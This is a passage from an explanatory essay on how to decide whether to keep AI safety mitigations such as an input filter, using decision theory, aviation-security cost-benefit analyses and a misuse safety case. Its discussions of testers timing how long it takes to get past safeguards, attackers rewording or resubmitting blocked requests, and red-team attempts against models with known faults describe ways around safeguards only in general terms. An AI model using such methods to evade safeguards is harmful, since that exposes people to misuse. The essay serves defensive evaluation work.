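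But dropping the significance test removes a protection. Whoever supplies the estimate and the damage figure now determines the outcome, and that may be the person who built the filter. An honest team can also go wrong by putting the raw result of a small test straight into the rule. With 400 prompts per arm, a useless filter appears to reduce harm by more than the break-even effect about 45% of the time, because one fewer harmful output in the filtered arm is enough. If the team had to show a significant reduction, it would keep a useless filter only 2.5% of the time.

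Claxton's argument holds against this objection only if the team calculates the expected benefit by combining the test result with a defensible prior. Taken at face value, the observed fall of 0.5 points would justify the filter, but the sceptical prior used earlier shrinks it to 0.15 points, which is below break-even. The damage figure must be defensible too, so the team can have someone with no stake in the filter set it before the test, and can publish the value at which the decision would change. Readers who think $100 is self-serving can then see that the engineer's case holds down to about $30.

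### How much evidence a removal needs

The stakes can also determine how strong a null result must be before a team acts on it. Kaur derives a threshold for a developer deciding whether to release a model. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. Releasing is the better choice on average if

P(unsafe) × L ≤ P(safe),

which means that the odds of the model being unsafe are at most 1/L. Since those odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, the test result justifies release only if

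likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds).

The same algebra applies to removing the filter. Wrongly removing it loses $800,000 a year and wrongly keeping it loses $200,000, so L is 4. The engineer's prior odds were 2.33, so removal would be justified only if the likelihood ratio fell below a threshold of about 0.11. The null result from the 800 prompts had a likelihood ratio of 0.83, far too weak to change the engineer's decision. A null result would have been strong enough if the test had about 90% power, which takes roughly 3,100 prompts per arm. The colleague's prior odds were 0.25, which gives a threshold of 1. This means the colleague had no preference before the test, so even a weak null result was enough to justify removal.

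The required sample grows slowly as the stakes rise. If each harmful output did $1,000 of damage instead of $100, L would be 49 and the engineer's threshold would fall to about 0.009. The test would then need about 5,600 prompts per arm, less than twice as many as at $100.

Testing takes many more prompts when the harm is rarer. Kaur imagines a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds, so the threshold is 0.01. Suppose the regulator is comparing two possible harm rates, one half the other. To favour the lower rate that strongly, a single model must complete 915 prompts without harm if the higher rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

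Kaur's formula improves on a fixed cut-off of 0.05, which stays the same however bad either mistake would be. But the formula covers only two hypotheses, and people can bias L as easily as they can bias a damage figure.

### Costs that are easy to miss

The filter's $200,000 covers only computing and wrongly blocked requests. The blocked requests may cost more than the company thinks, since a customer who is refused may leave for good. The filter also delays every request, and staff have to investigate complaints and update it. If that staff time cost $100,000 a year, the break-even effect would rise from 0.2 to 0.3 points. Tuning the filter also takes time that engineers could use to build a better one. The money already spent building the filter doesn't count, because dropping the filter won't recover it.

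The cost of false assurance is harder to estimate. If staff trust the filter and check the assistant's outputs less carefully, the harm rate might rise by 0.1 points, which would cost another $100,000 a year. Like deterrence, this effect wouldn't show up in a test that sends the same prompts to both arms.

The costs of a mitigation can be large. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) put the increase in direct American spending on domestic security after the attacks of 11 September 2001 at $85 billion for 2009 alone. They estimated another $47 billion in indirect costs, including $10 billion for the time passengers lost at airport screening and $3 billion for additional road deaths among people who drove to avoid it. Counting only the direct spending would have understated the total cost by more than a third.

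### Aviation security

Mueller and Stewart calculate the benefit of a security measure as the probability of a successful attack without it, times the losses from such an attack, times the share of the risk that the measure removes. Nobody knows the probability of a terrorist attack, so they set the benefit equal to the measure's cost and solve for that probability. Officials can then judge whether an attack is at least that likely. The same method works for the filter, except that the company knows how many risky requests it receives, so it solves for the filter's effect instead.

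In *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, Stewart and Mueller (2013) applied this method to three measures against hijackers who want to crash an airliner into a building. The measures are armed pilots, secondary barriers that block the way to the cockpit when its door opens during a flight, and air marshals, who are armed officers travelling among the passengers. The researchers assumed an attack would cost $50 billion.

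| Measure | Cost per year | Reduction in risk | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary barriers | $13.5 million | 5% | One in 200 years |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | 2% | One in 50 years |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1% | 2.4 a year |

The figure for air marshals includes $250 million for the seats, usually in first class, that airlines have to give them for free. This amount doesn't appear in the government's budget.

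The 1% is low because marshals are on few flights and other measures already stop most attacks. Stewart and Mueller assumed that the other measures would foil 93% of hijackings, and that a marshal would be on board 10% of the time and would almost always succeed. Marshals would then stop about a tenth of the remaining 7%. The best estimate was 0.6%, so rounding it up to 1% favoured the marshals. Without the rounding, the marshals would break even at four attacks a year. The last column is better read as attempted attacks, though Stewart and Mueller describe them as attacks that would "otherwise" succeed. The 1% is a share of all attempts, including those that other measures would foil.

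The case for the marshals is even weaker if the cheaper measures are in place, because the value of one measure depends on which others are present, as with overlapping filters. With secondary barriers on every aircraft and twice as many armed pilots, cutting the marshals' budget by three quarters would save $900 million a year and increase the risk by only 0.1 percentage points. By the same formula, that part of the budget would pay for itself only if there were 18 attempted attacks a year.

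None of these percentages comes from an experiment. Stewart and Mueller call them uncertain and subjective, and acknowledge that terrorists adapt and that removing one measure may change how well others work. For example, passengers might hesitate to tackle a hijacker if they expect a marshal to do it, which would make marshals even less valuable. The conclusion about marshals is still fairly robust. Even if marshals reduced risk twice as much as estimated and an attack caused twice the losses, there would have to be more than one attack every two years to justify their cost.

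The expected-value rule also assumes that the decision-maker is indifferent between a certain cost and an equal average loss. A small company that one disaster could bankrupt has good reason to pay more than the average loss, as people do when they buy insurance. Governments can absorb large losses more easily. *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks* (Stewart and Mueller, 2018) reports that even a very risk-averse official would have only a 48% chance of preferring to keep the marshals if the probability of an attack were 1% a year. It adds that few government agencies, if any, are that risk-averse about anything else. The gross disproportion test in British safety law builds in similar caution.

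### Quiet Skies

In June 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security ended Quiet Skies, a programme that singled out airline passengers who were not on any terrorist watchlist but whose travel patterns looked suspicious. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) searched them more thoroughly at checkpoints, and from 2018 air marshals also watched them during flights. The Hill's *Noem ending TSA Quiet Skies traveler surveillance program* quotes the department's explanation that the programme "has failed to stop a single terrorist attack" and cost $200 million a year.

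Quiet Skies stopped no attacks in the 13 years from 2012 to 2025, but this is very weak evidence against the programme. If an attack would cost $50 billion, the programme would have repaid its $200 million a year by stopping one every 250 years. At that rate, it would have about a 95% chance of stopping none in 13 years. If it were worth five times its cost, and so stopped an attack every 50 years, it would still have a 77% chance of stopping none. A useless programme would certainly stop none, so the likelihood ratio is 0.77. Someone who thought the programme was equally likely to be useless or worth five times its cost should therefore have lowered the probability that it was worth five times its cost from 50% to only about 44%. The count also excludes any attacks the programme deterred.

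The argument from cost doesn't depend on the absence of attacks. Stewart and Mueller's 2018 paper also covers behaviour detection officers, who looked for suspicious behaviour at airports and likewise cost $200 million a year. It assumes that they would disrupt 1% of bombing attempts. If Quiet Skies were equally effective against attacks that cost $50 billion each, it would break even only if terrorists attempted one every two and a half years. Known attempts on American airliners have been rarer than that, though security may itself have discouraged some. If Quiet Skies stopped 5% of attempts, it would break even at one every twelve and a half years, and the decision would be much closer.

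The TSA could not say which figure was nearer the truth. An audit by the DHS Office of Inspector General (2020) found that the agency had set no performance goals or measures to show whether the programme was effective. The TSA's administrator, David Pekoske, replied that 58 of the travellers it had monitored between 2014 and 2020 were later added to the government's terrorist watchlist. The Los Angeles Times' *TSA program kept surveilling some travelers without reason, audit finds* (2020) quotes his conclusion that the selected passengers were about 30 times as likely as a random passenger to pose a high risk. That is better evidence than a count of attacks because it suggests that the programme picked out riskier people, but it doesn't show that watching them on a plane prevented anything.

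The cost is also unclear. HSToday reports that Quiet Skies cost a total of about $1.2 million over roughly its first six years, before the marshals became involved. Most of the $200 million therefore probably pays for marshals' time. Ending the programme saves that money only if the government employs fewer marshals or gives them more useful work.

Other costs never appeared in the budget. Passengers lost privacy without knowing it, and a secret list can be misused. DHS alleged that officials had used Quiet Skies to target political opponents. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, called that a lie in *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to Play Politics* (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2025). In *Counterterrorism Security Conundrums and the Demerits of Watch-Listing*, Harper (2025) told a Senate committee that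 watchlists mainly protect agencies from blame if an attack succeeds. He argued that attacks are too rare to reveal a pattern these programmes could look for, and that the government should weigh what it spends against the lives and money it expects to save. If he is right about blame, officials will tend to overestimate the benefits, so someone outside the agency should provide the figures.

### From test results to estimated harm

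For some AI safeguards, the number of harmful outputs is a poor measure of damage. An attacker may need answers to dozens of dangerous questions, and a safeguard can help by making each answer slower to get. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could estimate harm from measurements of that delay. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level.

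The paper's imagined developer pays skilled testers to get a set of harmful requests past the safeguards and records how long each tester takes. It runs a separate test to estimate how much time people lose when it bans their accounts, and adds that to the total. These results go into what the paper calls an uplift model, along with expert estimates of how many people with little expertise attempt the harm each year, how long they will keep trying, how likely they are to succeed after a given amount of work, and how much damage a success would do. The model assumes that safeguards work only by adding time to every stage of an attempt, so that more people give up before they succeed.

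Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt some harm that takes 20 days of work with an AI assistant that has no safeguards. If 30% of them persist for 20 days, and 1% of those who persist succeed, there are three successes a year. If safeguards lengthen the work to 60 days and only 10% persist that long, there is one. At $1 million of damage per success, the safeguards prevent $2 million of damage a year, which the developer can compare with their cost.

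The estimate can change after release, as more people look for ways around the safeguards and share what they find. The developer in the example therefore keeps testing and promises to fix any serious weakness within a month. In one simulation, a technique that defeated all the safeguards took about three months to push the risk above the acceptable level.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They list six assumptions behind it and say some are false, though a developer can make them all cautious. For example, they assume that the number of attempts stays the same with or without safeguards, and that attackers gain nothing from the assistant except time. They think an uncertain model is usually better than none, but advise caution if the conclusion depends heavily on its details. They also warn that overly cautious estimates could raise false alarms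 and burden companies unnecessarily. The method works less well for harms that need only a few answers or happen too quickly for the developer to respond.

A cautious estimate that suits a safety case can also distort a decision about cost. To show that the remaining risk is acceptable, a developer can reasonably double the experts' estimate of the number of attempts. In the example, that would raise the remaining successes from one a year to two. But it would also raise the damage averted from $2 million to $4 million, making the safeguards look twice as valuable. When deciding whether safeguards are worth their cost, the developer should use its best estimate of each number, even if it uses more cautious ones in the safety case.

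## Choosing when no probability can be trusted

The expected-value rule needs a probability that the input filter works. The engineer estimates 66% and the colleague 17%, but a manager who trusts neither figure still has to decide whether to keep the filter. Decision theorists use the term "ambiguity" for uncertainty in which nobody can justify a single probability. They have proposed several rules for choosing under ambiguity, and these rules lead to different decisions about the filter.

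The economist Daniel Ellsberg gave the classic illustration in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). He asked people to imagine two urns of 100 balls each. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Drawing a ball of the chosen colour wins $100. Most people didn't mind which colour they bet on, but they preferred the known urn for a bet on red, and also for a bet on black. No set of probabilities can explain both preferences. Someone who thinks red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn must think black has more than a 50% chance there, and so should prefer the unknown urn for a bet on black.

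Ellsberg's other example is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People commonly preferred betting on red to betting on black, but preferred betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". Adding yellow to both bets reversed their preference, although a yellow ball would win the same prize in either bet. This violates the sure-thing principle, an axiom that the statistician Leonard Savage had used to argue that a rational person always acts as if they had definite probabilities.

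Ellsberg collected these answers informally, though he cites a nearly identical experiment that supported them. Some economists, including Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms. Others broke them and, after thinking it over, wanted to keep breaking them. Savage was in this second group when Ellsberg last tested him.

Ellsberg argued that ambiguity depends on how much information people have, how reliable it is and whether it conflicts. He expected ambiguity to be high when people's estimates differ widely or when the outcome depends on an unfamiliar opponent's tactics, and both are true of the filter. A small sample does not remove ambiguity. When he told people that two or four balls drawn from the unknown urn had split evenly between red and black, they became less reluctant to bet on that urn but still preferred the known one.

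### The worst case

Suppose the filter might either stop all harm or raise the harm rate from 2% to 2.2%. The table gives the company's yearly loss in units of $200,000, the filter's annual cost.

| | Filter works fully | Filter backfires |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the filter | 1 | 12 |
| Drop the filter | 10 | 10 |

Without the filter, 20,000 harmful outputs a year do $2 million of damage, or 10 units. A filter that works fully leaves only its own cost of 1 unit. A filter that backfires lets through 22,000 harmful outputs, which cost 11 units, and still costs 1 unit to run. (The test has already shown that this filter doesn't stop all harm, so the table describes what the team might have thought beforehand.)

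If the manager had a single probability p that the filter works, keeping it would have an expected loss of 12 − 11p, which is below 10 if p is more than 2/11, or about 18%.

The statistician Abraham Wald studied a rule that needs no probabilities, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Economists call it maxmin because it maximises the minimum payoff. The worst outcome is a loss of 12 with the filter and 10 without it, so the maxmin choice is to drop the filter.

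Worst-case reasoning doesn't always favor precaution. After a null result, the filter's effect is in doubt, so maxmin would drop the filter even if the requests were more dangerous. If the damage could be ten times as large, the worst loss would be 100 without the filter and 111 with it. Maxmin supports a safeguard when people are unsure how large the danger is but trust the safeguard. If the team knew that the filter halved the harm, the worst losses would be 100 without it and 51 with it, so maxmin would keep it.

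According to the economist Charles Manski's *Econometrics for Decision Making* (2019), Wald thought the rule reasonable when no prior exists or the experimenter doesn't know it. Savage called it "ultrapessimistic" and objected that in some cases its user would act as if completely ignorant, no matter how much evidence they had. Manski notes that this happens with data from randomised trials. Running more prompts can never completely rule out a backfire, so a team that considers every possible harm rate would drop the filter whatever the results.

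The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a less pessimistic rule, which takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst outcomes. If the worst outcome has weight w, keeping the filter scores 12w + (1 − w), or 1 + 11w, and dropping it scores 10. Under this rule, the manager keeps the filter if w is below 9/11, or about 82%. In this small table, the weight works just like a probability that the filter backfires, but it is meant to describe how cautious the manager wants to be. The rule provides no way to choose the weight. It also leaves out every outcome between the best and the worst, however likely they are.

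### Regret

Savage proposed another rule in 1951, called minimax regret, which is to choose the action with the smallest maximum regret. An action's regret is its loss minus the loss from the best action for the state that turns out to be true. If the filter works, a company that dropped it loses 10 when it could have lost 1, so its regret is 9. If the filter backfires, a company that kept it loses 12 when it could have lost 10, so its regret is 2. Keeping the filter has the smaller maximum regret, so a company following this rule would keep it.

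Under maxmin, the company would drop the filter because the rule compares total losses, including harm that would occur with or without the filter. Regret excludes that unavoidable harm. If the damage could be ten times as large, the maximum regret would be 11 for keeping the filter and 99 for dropping it, so under the regret rule, greater potential damage strengthens the case for keeping it.

Under minimax regret, the company would drop the filter only if a backfire could cost it more than 9 units. The filter itself costs 1 unit, so the additional harm would have to exceed 8 units, which requires a harm rate above 3.6%. If the true rate were 3.6%, the filtered arm would have produced six or fewer harmful outputs only about 1% of the time. The test is therefore reassuring about the kinds of harm it could detect, but these do not include harm from users who reword blocked requests.

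A well-known objection is that adding an option nobody would choose can reverse the rule's result. Suppose the company could also buy a system that catches reworded requests. If the filter backfires because of rewording, this system is very effective and the loss is only 2. Otherwise, it blocks so many harmless requests that the loss is 15.

| | Regret if the filter works | Regret if it backfires | Maximum regret |
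|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the filter | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Drop the filter | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Buy the new system | 14 | 0 | 14 |

The minimax-regret choice is now to drop the filter, even though the new system ranks last under the same rule and the losses from keeping or dropping the filter haven't changed. The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to such reversals in 1954 and considered the problem very serious. Manski replies that a reversal matters only if it leads to worse results. The rule need never choose an option that is worse than another in some state and no better in any. Manski also cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that consistency axioms can't by themselves show whether a decision rule is good.

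Those replies defend the rule against the charge that it is irrational, but a team could still abuse it. Someone who wanted to remove the filter could keep proposing options until one reversed the result. Before anyone calculates the regrets, the team should therefore agree on a list of options it would seriously consider.

### Filtering part of the traffic

The company might be able to filter only a share f of its requests. Suppose the filter's cost and effect are both proportional to f. The regret is then 9(1 − f) if the filter works, because some requests go unfiltered, and 2f if it backfires. Under minimax regret, the company picks the f that makes these equal, which is 9/11, or about 82% of requests. The maximum regret is then 18/11 units, or about $327,000 a year, compared with $400,000 if the company filters everything.

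Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, gives a general formula for such splits, which produces the same 9/11. He defends splitting as diversification, because dividing people between two treatments guarantees some mistakes but limits their size, whereas giving everyone the same treatment risks one large mistake. Under maxmin, a manager would not split the traffic, because every additional filtered request makes the worst case worse. A manager with a single probability would have no reason to split it either, unless that probability were exactly 2/11.

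The calculation suits medicine better than security because an attacker can resubmit a blocked request, while a patient can't keep asking until they get the other treatment. If the company randomly chose which requests to filter, an attacker would reach the unfiltered 18% after five or six attempts on average, so the filter's benefit would not be proportional to the share of traffic it covers. Assigning whole accounts would make repeated attempts harder, but attackers can open more accounts.

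### A range of probabilities

A manager who can't accept a single probability may still accept a range. Suppose the company's experts put the chance that the filter works between 10% and 60%. The expected loss from keeping the filter then ranges from 10.9 at 10% to 5.4 at 60%, while the loss from dropping it is still 10.

In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a version of maxmin that evaluates each option at the least favourable probability in the range. For the filter that probability is 10%, which gives an expected loss of 10.9, so dropping it is the better choice under their rule. If the lowest estimate had been 20%, the expected loss would have been 9.8 and keeping the filter would have been the better choice.

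Their rule can explain Ellsberg's results. If someone thinks the chance of red in the unknown urn is between 40% and 60%, a bet on red is worth only $40 in the worst case, and so is a bet on black. Either bet on the known urn is worth $50. As Ellsberg pointed out, the older rules, plain maxmin and Hurwicz's, can't explain these preferences. They treat all the bets as equal because each has the same best and worst payoffs, $100 and nothing.

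But a rule that explains how people choose isn't necessarily a good guide for a safety team. In this version of maxmin, only the least favourable estimate counts. A range from 10% to 99% gives the same decision as a range from 10% to 15%, so one pessimistic expert could overrule everybody else. Minimax regret uses both ends of the range. The maximum average regret is 1.8 for keeping the filter, at a probability of 10%, and 5.4 for dropping it, at 60%, so a team following this rule would keep the filter.

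Under Truman Bewley's rule, the company departs from the status quo only if every probability in the range favours the change. At 10% it would do better without the filter and at 60% it would do better with it, so it keeps the filter if it already has one and doesn't install one if it doesn't. It would install a filter only if the whole range were above 18%, and remove one only if the whole range were below that.

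Bewley's rule prevents a team from switching the filter on and off each time someone revises an estimate. The drawback is that the decision depends on what is already in place, even if it got there by accident. Suppose a fault turns the filter off and nobody notices for six months. Under Bewley's rule, the same estimates would lead the company to restore the filter if the status quo is the system its engineers designed, but to leave it off if the status quo is the system that has been running.

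### Ruling out a backfire

The harm from a backfire is the hardest number in the table to defend. If the team could rule out a backfire, the worst case would be a useless filter, with a loss of 11 units (10 from harmful outputs and 1 for the filter itself).

| Rule | Worst case is a backfire (loss of 12) | Worst case is a useless filter (loss of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| One probability | Keep if the chance it works is above 18% | Keep if the chance is above 10% |
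| Maxmin | Drop | Drop |
| Maxmin, range of 10% to 60% | Drop | Tie |
| Minimax regret | Keep | Keep |
| Minimax regret with partial use | Filter 82% of traffic | Filter 90% of traffic |
| Hurwicz | Keep if the weight on the worst case is below 82% | Keep if the weight is below 90% |
| Bewley, range of 10% to 60% | Keep the status quo | Keep the status quo, but only just |

Plain maxmin still drops the filter, because a loss of 11 is worse than a loss of 10. The two options would tie only if the filter added no loss. Someone who followed this rule would never accept an added loss for a safeguard that might turn out to be useless, which rules out nearly all safeguards.

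The change matters more for the rules that use a range. At the lowest estimate, 10%, the company would now do equally well with or without the filter. If that estimate rose to 11%, the company would do better with the filter at every probability in the range. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, it would keep the filter, and under Bewley's rule, even a company without a filter would install one.

The best case in the table is also too optimistic, given the six harmful outputs in the filtered arm. Suppose the filter can at best halve the harm, so that the company loses 6 units when the filter works. If the filter might also backfire, the maximum regret is 2 for keeping it and 4 for dropping it. Under minimax regret, the company still keeps the filter, or applies it to two thirds of traffic if partial use is allowed. A manager with a single probability would now keep the filter only if they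 put the chance of a halving above one in three.

### Choosing by the better result

Regret can also help a team choose a rule for acting on test results. In any given state, the expected regret of such a rule is the probability that it leads to the wrong choice times the loss from that choice. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, uses this idea to criticise the medical convention of keeping the standard treatment unless a trial shows that a new one is significantly better. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of adopting a useless treatment and a 10% to 20% chance of missing a good one, but the theory of hypothesis testing doesn't justify those figures. Like Kaur, he objects that a fixed cut-off doesn't depend on how bad each mistake would be, and he adds that tests are poorly suited to choosing among more than two treatments.

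In *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions*, Manski (2019) imagines a cancer that patients survive for an average of one year on the standard treatment. A new treatment might reduce this to four months or extend it to five years. If the new treatment is worse, a conventional test has a 5% chance of adopting it, and patients would lose eight months. The regret, which is the chance of the error multiplied by the survival lost, is about 12 days. If the new treatment is better, the test has a 20% chance of rejecting it, and patients would lose four years, so the regret is nearly ten months. Swapping the two error rates would reduce the maximum regret from nearly ten months to about two and a half.

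Manski's real example is an early trial of the drugs lopinavir and ritonavir for severe COVID-19. Of 99 patients on the drugs, 19 died within 28 days, compared with 25 of the 100 who received only standard care. Mortality was 5.8 percentage points lower on the drugs, with a 95% confidence interval from 17.3 points lower to 5.7 points higher. The trial's investigators concluded that they had seen no benefit. Manski says a doctor might reasonably have seen the result as suggestive evidence for the drugs. He accepts that it can make sense to put the burden of proof on a new treatment when the standard one works well, but in early 2020 no standard treatment for severe COVID-19 worked well.

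He is right that the trial didn't show the drugs were useless. But later in 2020 RECOVERY, a much larger British trial, found that the drugs did not reduce deaths, so a doctor who acted on the early figures would have been wrong. One mistake doesn't refute his argument, because the argument is about how a rule performs over many trials, but it shows why people want protection against being misled by promising results from small samples.

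Manski's alternative is to choose the treatment with the better average result. When a trial has two arms of equal size and each patient either succeeds or fails, this is exactly the minimax regret rule if ties split patients evenly between the treatments. In many other common designs, it is close to the minimax regret rule. Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*, calculated how many patients each rule requires to keep the maximum regret to one percentage point of success. Choosing the better average requires 145 patients per arm. A one-sided significance test at the 5% level requires 3,488 per arm because it so often rejects treatments that are moderately better.

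The rule has to account for the filter's cost, so the team should keep the filter if its observed benefit exceeds the break-even effect of 0.2 percentage points. There were 8 harmful outputs without the filter and 6 with it, so under this rule the team would keep it.

The next table shows each rule's expected regret per year, for this rule and the two burden-of-proof rules, if the filter cuts the harm rate from 2% to 1% and if it does nothing.

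| Rule | If the filter halves the harm | If the filter does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Remove unless someone proves a benefit | $632,000 | $5,000 |
| Keep unless someone proves that removal is safe | About $8,000 | About $174,000 |
| Choose the better result, after costs | About $120,000 | About $90,000 |

Choosing the option with the better result is wrong about 15% of the time if the filter halves the harm and about 45% of the time if it does nothing. A 45% error rate would be far too high for a significance test, but each of those errors costs only $200,000 a year. Across all possible effects of the filter, including an increase in harm, the maximum regret would be about $200,000 for this rule and $700,000 for requiring proof of benefit.

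A team that plans a test for the usual 80% power, with 2,300 prompts per arm, accepts a 20% chance of losing a filter worth $800,000 a year, or an expected regret of $160,000 a year. Choosing the option with the better test result has a slightly lower expected regret with only 400 prompts. Manski gives a similar example from a melanoma trial that compared surgery with observation. The trial enrolled 1,939 patients, but he and Tetenov calculated that 488 would have been enough to keep regret within the level its planners had implicitly accepted.

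The rule's weakness is that a tiny change in the data can reverse the decision. The company keeps the filter if it counts 8 harmful outputs without it and 7 with it, but drops the filter if both counts are 8. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2022), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, give the example of a treatment with 100 successes and 99 failures. Choosing the better average would give the treatment to everyone, but if one success had been a failure, nobody would get it.

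Kitagawa and colleagues propose squaring the regret before averaging it, so that large mistakes count for more. In their example, the resulting rule would treat 54% of people, or 46% if one outcome had been different. Under a similar calculation, the filter would cover roughly two thirds of traffic. In an example with a single observation, choosing the option with the better average had a 16% chance of the largest possible regret. Their rule had a 1.4% chance of coming close to that, but it raised average regret from 0.16 to 0.21.

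No rule for acting on test results can make up for a test that leaves out part of the problem. Manski and Tetenov show that if a trial can't include some share of the population, and nothing is known about how those people would respond, the maximum regret could rise by that share times the full range of outcomes. In the earlier example, 1% of risky requests were in cipher and the test included none of them. This gap alone could add one percentage point of regret, or $1 million a year, which is far more than the team could save by choosing a better rule for the requests it did test.

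### The case for using one probability anyway

Many Bayesians think none of these rules is necessary. Someone who satisfies Savage's axioms acts as if they had a single probability, whether or not they can state it. In the original table, a manager who keeps the filter acts as if the chance that it works is above 18%, and one who drops it acts as if the chance is below that. Since the manager makes this judgement even without naming a figure, they could instead ask directly whether the chance is above 18%.

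The manager can still do this with a range by averaging it. If every figure from 10% to 60% seems equally credible, the average is 35%. Keeping the filter then has an expected loss of 8.15, and the manager should keep it.

Manski doesn't object to this method when someone has a credible prior. He complains that Bayesians have never agreed on how to find one. Some recommend a default prior for people who have none, but they disagree about which default to use, and the choice can change the decision. Giving every possibility the same probability makes the result depend on how many possibilities the team lists. If the team lists two, that the filter works or that it backfires, each gets 50%. If the team adds a third, that the filter does nothing, the probability that it works falls to 33%, though nobody has learned anything new. Ellsberg accepted that people can usually combine their information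 into one estimate. He thought they could still reasonably ask how much that estimate was worth, and act more cautiously if it wasn't worth much.

For the filter, the Bayesian reply is stronger than in many other cases, because the manager needs to know only whether the probability is above 18%. A manager who can't choose between 30% and 60% can keep the filter anyway. If the credible range runs from 10% to 60%, the choice is harder. Minimax regret is then a better guide than maxmin, because it accounts for the $1.8 million a year the company would lose by dropping a filter that works.

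## When to gather more evidence, and how to try removing a mitigation

A manager who is unsure how likely the input filter is to work can pay for another test before choosing whether to keep it. The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after that test instead of now. It can't exceed the value of perfect information, which is the expected loss from the best choice today minus the expected loss if the manager could learn whether the filter works before choosing. *Using social values in the prioritization of research* credits this measure to Raiffa and Schlaifer.

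In the earlier example, the filter either works fully or backfires. Measured in units of $200,000 a year, keeping it loses 1 if it works and 12 if it backfires, and dropping it loses 10 either way. If there is a 60% chance that it works, keeping it has an expected loss of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 12 = 5.4, which is less than 10, so the manager keeps it. A manager who knew whether the filter would work would drop it only if it was going to backfire, for an expected loss of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.8 units, or $160,000 a year. Multiplying the 40% chance that keeping the filter is a mistake by the 2 units the mistake would cost gives the same figure more quickly.

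Information has no value if no result would change the choice. A manager might be unsure of the filter's exact benefit but certain that it lies between 0.3 and 1 percentage points. Since the filter breaks even at 0.2 points, the manager should keep it whatever the result of a test. Likewise, a study of chatbot reminders could be valuable to legislators but not to the companies, which must send them anyway.

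Information is worth most when the decision is close. The engineer is 66% sure that the filter halves the harm rate and otherwise thinks it does nothing, so there is a 34% chance that keeping it wastes $200,000 a year. Perfect information is therefore worth $68,000 a year to the engineer. The colleague, who is only 17% sure that the filter works, would drop it and risk losing $800,000 a year, so perfect information is worth $136,000 a year to the colleague.

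A real test is worth less than perfect information. Suppose the engineer looks only at whether a new test finds a significant reduction in harm. With 2,300 prompts per arm, a null result would lower the engineer's belief that the filter works from 66% to about 29%, which is still above the 20% at which the filter pays for itself. The engineer would keep the filter whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing when used this way, even though it has 80% power. With 3,800 prompts per arm, a null result would lower the belief to about 9%, and the engineer would drop the filter. The test would then be worth about $40,000 a year, after allowing for the small chance of dropping a filter that works.

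Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) explain in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* that a study is worth running if this expected gain exceeds its cost, and that the best sample size maximises the difference between the two. They also describe how to value information about a single input. For example, the damage from a harmful output might be either $50 or $150, with equal probability, instead of a certain $100. Learning which figure is correct would be worth $27,500 a year to the colleague, who would keep the filter only if the damage were $150. It would be worth nothing to the engineer, who would keep the filter in either case. The colleague might therefore do better to study the costs of past incidents than to send more prompts.

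In medicine, the same calculation can rule out a long trial but still support a shorter study. *Decision uncertainty and value of further research* examines a device for repairing a weakened main artery in the abdomen, which nobody had tested in a randomised trial. Few patients in the UK could benefit from it, so perfect information would be worth only about £11 million, too little to justify a long, expensive trial. But most of the uncertainty was about deaths during or soon after the operation, so a trial with a short follow-up, or even a well-designed study without randomisation, might be enough.

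### Tests that tell good from bad

A test that usually turns out differently for safe and unsafe systems can provide more evidence than a much larger test that doesn't. Kaur gives the example of an expert who tries to make a model produce a harmful output. Suppose the attempt succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A failed attempt is then only a ninth as probable for an unsafe model as for a safe one. Fixed prompts would need to produce about 4,400 harmless answers to provide the same evidence, if unsafe models gave harmful answers 0.1% of the time and safe models 0.05%.

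If the expert also succeeded against 85% of safe models, a failure would be two thirds as likely for an unsafe model as for a safe one. Five failures in a row would then provide less evidence than a single failure in the first case. A high success rate against unsafe models therefore means little on its own. Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the formula, and they don't describe any real test.

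To measure that success rate, a team needs a positive control, which is a system known to have the fault. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the fault. Ten attempts against the control give only a rough estimate. If nine succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. If the true rate were 55%, and the rate against safe models were still 10%, a failed attempt would only halve the odds that a model is unsafe. A hundred prompts from one expert, each based on the last reply, count as one attempt.

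The filter's team can run a second test that is much better than the first at showing whether the filter works. Eight of the 400 prompts sent with the filter off produced harmful outputs. The team can pass those eight prompts through the filter and count how many it blocks. A filter that does nothing would block none of them, while one that stops half of all harm would block about four and have a one in 256 chance of blocking none.

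If the filter blocks none of the eight, the engineer's confidence that it halves the harm rate should fall from 66% to less than 1%. If it blocks four, the 95% interval for the share of harm it stops is 16% to 84%, which is entirely above the 10% it needs to break even. If it blocks only one, the result would not settle whether the filter breaks even.

| Test | Prompts needed | Value to the engineer per year |
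|---|---|---|
| 2,300 per arm, read as significant or not | 4,600 | $0 |
| 3,800 per arm, read as significant or not | 7,600 | About $40,000 |
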